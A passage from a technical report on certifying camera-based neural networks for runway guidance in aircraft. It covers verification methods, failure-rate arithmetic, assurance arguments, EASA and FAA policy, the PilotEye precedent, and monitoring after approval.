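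Checking a grid of poses instead of images doesn't solve the problem. The engineer could generate one image for each pose and store the corrections, but the system would need to know its pose to look up the right one, and the pose is what it has to find. Each pose also has many possible images, depending on the light and weather.

### Choosing a method

The engineer can start by listing the inputs of each learned component and the models available for them:

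| Input and available model | Method | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about five numbers, with a table of correct outputs | Check every grid point and add a Safety Net | Agreement with the table for rounded inputs |
| A few numbers, with written limits on the output | Formal verification of the network | Proof that the output stays within the limits |
| A few numbers, with a model of the vehicle's motion | Closed-loop formal analysis | Proof or a counterexample, under the model's assumptions |
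| Image of a simple known shape on a plain background | Geometric camera model | A bound for ideal images, possibly a very loose one |
| Image, with a realistic simulator | Failure search and importance sampling | Types of failure, and rates that hold in the simulator |
| Image, with no reliable model of the scene | Recorded flights at airports absent from training | Failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴ |

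The second row suits a small network that sets the Kalman filter's noise value from a few sensor readings. No table of correct noise values exists, but the engineer can prove that the output never falls below a chosen minimum. If the software enforces that minimum on the network's output, the proof is unnecessary.

The required failure rate determines whether one method is enough. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. For lower rates, the engineer has to combine the network with a monitor and measure them separately. If the monitor may miss only one failure in 10,000, showing this takes 30,000 independent network failures. Importance sampling can supply these failures for isolated corner errors, which are easy to simulate, but it cannot show how often the network picks a taxiway instead of the runway or whether the monitor would detect that error.

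None of these methods alone can verify a full-size runway network to 10⁻⁷. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a review of current verification methods, also concludes that safety assurance still needs significant advances.

Failure search should come early, while the network is still easy to retrain, and should use only the training and validation airports, so that the test airports remain new to the network.

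## Making the case to a certification authority

To get the system approved, the applicant has to present the evidence as an argument that an assessor can check. An assurance argument begins with one claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also states the assumptions that link the evidence to the claims. An assessor is most likely to find a gap in these assumptions.

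### An argument for the runway system

Suppose the camera guides the aircraft whenever it loses satellite navigation, and the system must meet the Category I integrity figure. The top claim is that, within the approved conditions, the position error exceeds the alert limit without a timely alert on fewer than one approach in five million. The applicant allots half of this 2×10⁻⁷ risk to ordinary noise and half to hazardous network errors. If the network makes such an error on at most one approach in 1,000, the monitors may miss at most one in 10,000 of these errors.

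| Claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail | Does insight into the network help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft uses the camera only in the approved conditions | Reviewed code; tests outside each limit | The list of conditions is complete | Yes, it can expose a missing condition |
| The network makes a hazardous error on at most one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 independent approaches at new airports without such an error | Service conditions resemble the test conditions | Yes, it can show what the network relies on |
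| The monitors miss at most one of these errors in 10,000 | 30,000 independent hazardous errors without a miss | Errors in service resemble the test errors | Yes, it can suggest which errors to provoke |
| The protection level covers ordinary noise | Overbound from recorded flights; reviewed pose solver | The error tails beyond the data are no heavier than assumed | Little |
| The aircraft can go around safely after any alert | Timing tests, terrain analysis, flight tests | The climb needs nothing that the fault has corrupted | No |
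| The aircraft runs the network that the team tested | Checksum; repeated tests on the aircraft's computer | Later hardware changes do not alter the outputs | No |

The applicant can measure the network's error rate and the monitors' miss rate without knowing why the network makes errors. Understanding the causes helps in judging whether those rates will hold in service.

The claim about the monitors is the weakest. Few of the 30,000 errors can come from real flights, so the applicant has to provoke most of them artificially. Suppose the monitors catch every provoked error, but one real error in 100 is a parallel runway that they always miss. The rate of missed errors is then

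10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per approach,

which is 100 times the permitted 10⁻⁷. The applicant can repair the argument by narrowing the top claim to exclude airports with parallel runways.

### What EASA asks for

EASA sets out its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 groups these expectations into four blocks: an analysis of the application and its risks, AI assurance, human factors, and safety risk mitigation. It also partly applies its guidelines to two systems similar to the running example, Daedalean's visual landing guidance and Boeing's automatic taxiing.

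The analysis starts by assigning the system an AI level based on how it shares work with people. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. A display that shows the camera position to a pilot would probably be Level 1. If the autopilot follows the camera while the pilot supervises, the system looks more like Level 2. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so an applicant who counts on the pilot to catch errors must show that the pilot can realistically do so.

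The AI level is separate from the design assurance level, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if their developers trained them offline on labelled examples, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American policy by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies. They also report that EASA does not lower the level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

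That last rule may conflict with ASTM F3269, which puts the required assurance level on the monitor, switch and fallback rather than on the network. An applicant who plans to use the standard this way should settle the question with EASA before building the system.

Learning assurance is EASA's substitute for tracing code to requirements. It consists of planned activities that give confidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements on new inputs. Conventional development follows a V, down from system requirements to code and back up through tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For the runway network, the work goes roughly like this:

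1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from the system's, such as the permitted pixel error at each distance.
2. They specify, collect and label the images, then check that the data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled.
3. They train the network and record the data, settings and software that produced each version.
4. They test the trained network on independent data and estimate how well the results carry over to new inputs.
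5. They transfer the network to the aircraft's computer and show that the transfer has not degraded it.
6. They combine it with the solver, monitors and autopilot, and test the whole system against the original requirements.

The tests in step 4 matter more than for ordinary software because code coverage, a standard measure of test quality, doesn't work for neural networks. Testers normally record which parts of the code their tests have run to find the parts they missed. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the units of a neural network to some degree, so a single image can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

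EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. This is one of the hardest objectives to meet, as Daedalean's calculation with the FAA showed. EASA sponsored a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods.

In EASA's guidance, explainability serves engineers and investigators, who need to understand how the network produces its results, and pilots, who need information that helps them use the system. Daedalean's experiment of blurring parts of an image gives engineers evidence of how the network works. For pilots, a message that the camera position is unavailable because the runway markings are hidden may be enough.

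The guidance does not require a full explanation of every weight. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, when a network cannot be fully understood, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. Monitors and a fallback are natural choices for these measures, so they support learning assurance but do not replace it.

### Rules that are still drafts

None of this is yet a binding aviation rule. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and says in the foreword that the document is not definitive guidance. It can still affect an application for certification, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which settles a question within a single certification project.

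On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says the rules cover assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, and are limited to supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to connect this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

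Issue 03 of the concept paper is also only a proposal. EASA (2026) released it on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. A supervised corner-finding network used with a pilot on board needs none of these additions, so the applicant can begin with Issue 02 and check the final Issue 03 for changes.

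Industry is writing its own standard through EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, which calls it ED-324, and the US-based SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set out industry's best practices for developing aeronautical products that use AI.

The standard is also late. The committee has existed since 2019, and EUROCAE (2025) opened a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting that month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027. An applicant who starts now has to follow a draft and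 leave time to repeat work if the final text differs.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA works from individual applications, using its existing certification process where it can and settling new questions in an Issue Paper, which records the evidence a particular project needs. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with narrow, low-criticality functions and with networks that do not change after deployment.

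Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins treated it as level D because a poor recommendation has minor effects and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins described the neural network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results in a white paper. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The approved Issue Paper applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

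The cruise network is much easier to check than a runway detector because it replaces a slow conventional algorithm, which engineers can use to calculate a reference answer for as many inputs as they like. No algorithm supplies the correct runway corners for every possible camera image.

Applicants can tell more easily in advance what evidence to collect under the European approach, but it rules out levels A and B for now. The American approach leaves more room to negotiate, but applicants can infer little about the FAA's requirements for landing guidance from an agreement about altitude advice.

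*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June 2026, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. This goes further than the FAA, which prefers existing methods, but like the FAA's approach, the report addresses practical assurance. It also examines runtime monitoring and contingency plans. The research ended in September 2024, so the report does not assess the European drafts of 2025 and 2026.

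### PilotEye, a precedent without an approval

The closest precedent for a camera-based network is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the avionics maker Avidyne. It warns the pilot of a light aircraft about other aircraft, birds, drones and gliders ahead, including those that transmit no position. According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, and EASA was reviewing the system at the same time. Daedalean later applied to EASA for approval of a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, which AIN (2025) describes as a test case for both regulators.

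Both versions aim for level C. Staff from the two authorities spent several weeks at Daedalean's offices and had completed two of four audits by June 2025, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), which is based largely on the company's account. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, an October 2025 profile by the American pilots' association AOPA, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says the regulators follow each other's progress so that their requirements agree from the beginning.

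The expected approval date has moved several times. An old Daedalean roadmap gave 2023. Warwick reported early 2025 in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, and AIN later gave the end of 2025. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) quoted EASA's AI programme manager as saying that the framework allowed a first Level 1 approval in 2025.

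The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes (Destinus, 2026). It says work on civil aviation will continue. In its announcement, Destinus calls Daedalean's technologies "certified" but names no certificate or approved product. There appears to have been no public announcement of an approval for PilotEye by autumn 2026. Other applicants can learn from how the authorities reviewed PilotEye, but they cannot yet cite it as an approved neural network.

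Even an approval of PilotEye would not settle the case for a sole navigation source, which can lead the aircraft off its path while the display looks normal. PilotEye does not steer the aircraft, and if it misses a glider, the pilot can still look out of the window, though a pilot who relies on the system may do so less. A false warning distracts the pilot and may cause an unnecessary turn. PilotEye also needs no bound on the error in the aircraft's own position.

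In its roadmap, Daedalean planned level C for landing guidance that assists a pilot and level B for an emergency system that lands the aircraft itself. For large aircraft, authorities usually allow a failure condition associated with level C about once in 10⁵ flight hours, and one associated with level B about once in 10⁷. The levels govern how rigorously engineers develop the system but do not measure how often its network errs. A level C approval would therefore not prove that PilotEye misses an aircraft less than once in 10⁵ hours.

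### Whether approval should require insight into the network

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says that "Aviation safety cannot rely on opaque 'black box' logic", according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposed European rules. The association wants people to be able to examine how a system produced its output, especially after a failure. It also fears that an AI system outside its operating conditions may give an invented answer without any warning to the user.

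Valentin and colleagues take a more moderate position. They think learning assurance should also include monitoring a network's internal representation, and they propose their list of features as a way to do this.

By contrast, F3269 relies on trusted parts to limit a function that engineers cannot fully verify, and Mehmood and colleagues replace advance verification of the controllers with runtime checks. On this view, an assessor needs to know what the aircraft can do after the checks have intervened, but does not need an explanation of the network.

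For navigation, the argument for external checks is convincing when other sensors can bound the position without the camera. Understanding the network would add little to that bound.

The argument fails when no such sensor is available, for example when an aircraft that lost satellite signals long ago approaches one of two identical parallel runways. The Stanford detector would not help in that case either, so the applicant needs a ground beacon or a narrower operating domain.

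The pilots' concern about accident investigation is harder to answer with a monitor. A monitor can show that the camera disagreed with the altimeter, but not why the network misidentified the corners, and engineers who don't know the reason may fix the wrong thing. That risk is a good reason to require recordings and tools for examining the network, but it is not evidence that such tools can establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁷.

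An authority could reasonably approve an opaque network as a cross-check, or as an aid at level C, based on external evidence supported by learning assurance. If the network is the sole source at level A or B, external monitors would have to meet the numerical requirement on their own, and no published evidence for a runway network comes close to showing that they can. Internal evidence should support such an application by exposing weaknesses that tests have not covered, but an assessor should not accept it as a reason to allow a weaker monitor.

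### Road and rail

Road-vehicle standards address the same problem in different terms. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has malfunctioned, for example when a camera function misreads a scene. A runway-detection network fails in the same way when it computes correctly but marks a taxiway as the runway. Under the standard, developers reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including on data, development and the safety argument. Neither document gives a protection level for a car's position, so the developer has to set and justify one.

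Railway signalling in Europe already uses a formal safety case under EN 50129, which an independent assessor reviews. The argument for the runway system would fit this format, but the numerical safety target would be no easier to meet. The highest safety level corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours. Showing that by testing alone would take 3×10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one train. A neural network that helps to decide which track a train is on would therefore need an independent check, such as a transponder fixed to the track.

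### Duties after approval

Approval depends on assumptions about runways, weather and equipment that can stop being true. The European proposal would require organisations to define performance indicators, look for deviations and keep traceable records.

For the runway system, a useful record includes the network's corner estimates and their uncertainties, the monitors' results, the other sensors' positions and the software version. Images take more space. A 150-second approach at ten images a second produces 1,500 images, which take 9 GB if the recorder keeps every 3,000 by 2,000 pixel greyscale image uncompressed. The 224 by 224 crops take only 75 MB, but they cannot show whether the system cropped the wrong part of the image. Adding one full image a second to the crops takes another 0.9 GB.

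Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or the network's performance. Fresh paint, new lights or an ageing camera can cause it. It shows up in averages much sooner than in rare alarms. Suppose an airport has ten camera approaches a day, each with 50 independent corner checks, and the squared misfit normally averages 2. If the corner errors become 5 per cent wider, the average rises to 2.2. After a week, noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the change is easy to detect.

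The misfit does not reveal errors that shift all the corners together, so the operator should also track the average difference between camera and satellite positions at each airport. A constant difference at one airport may mean its database is wrong. A similar change at all airports, but on only one aircraft, suggests that aircraft's camera has moved.

Even a large fleet will take years to confirm the rate of the rarest errors. After a year of 1,000 camera-monitored approaches a day without an undetected hazardous error, a fleet can claim a rate below about 8×10⁻⁶, which is still 40 times the Category I limit. Each flight also needs another accurate position for comparison, because otherwise nobody would notice the errors.

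After an incident, investigators should first replay the recording through the same software version and check that it gives the same output. They can then establish which claim in the assurance argument failed. If the monitors detected an error of a known type, the argument may still hold, as long as such errors are no more frequent than assumed. If the monitors missed the error, the operator should stop camera approaches in the affected conditions until the applicant has revised the argument.

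EASA's proposal does not permit a certified network to learn in operation. Developers have to retrain it offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. Gouverneur told the journalist Alex Scerri that Daedalean likewise locks its traffic detector's network after verification and can load improved versions as periodic updates.

After any retraining, the team has to measure both the network's error rate and the monitors' miss rate again, even if the monitors have not changed. New hardware can also change the results, and EASA expects the team to use an impact analysis to decide which checks it must repeat.

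The team can do some of this work without flying again by running the new network on images recorded during earlier approaches. But images that engineers used to correct the network can no longer serve as independent tests, so the applicant should reserve recordings from some airports for each new release. The final checks still require closed-loop simulation and test flights.
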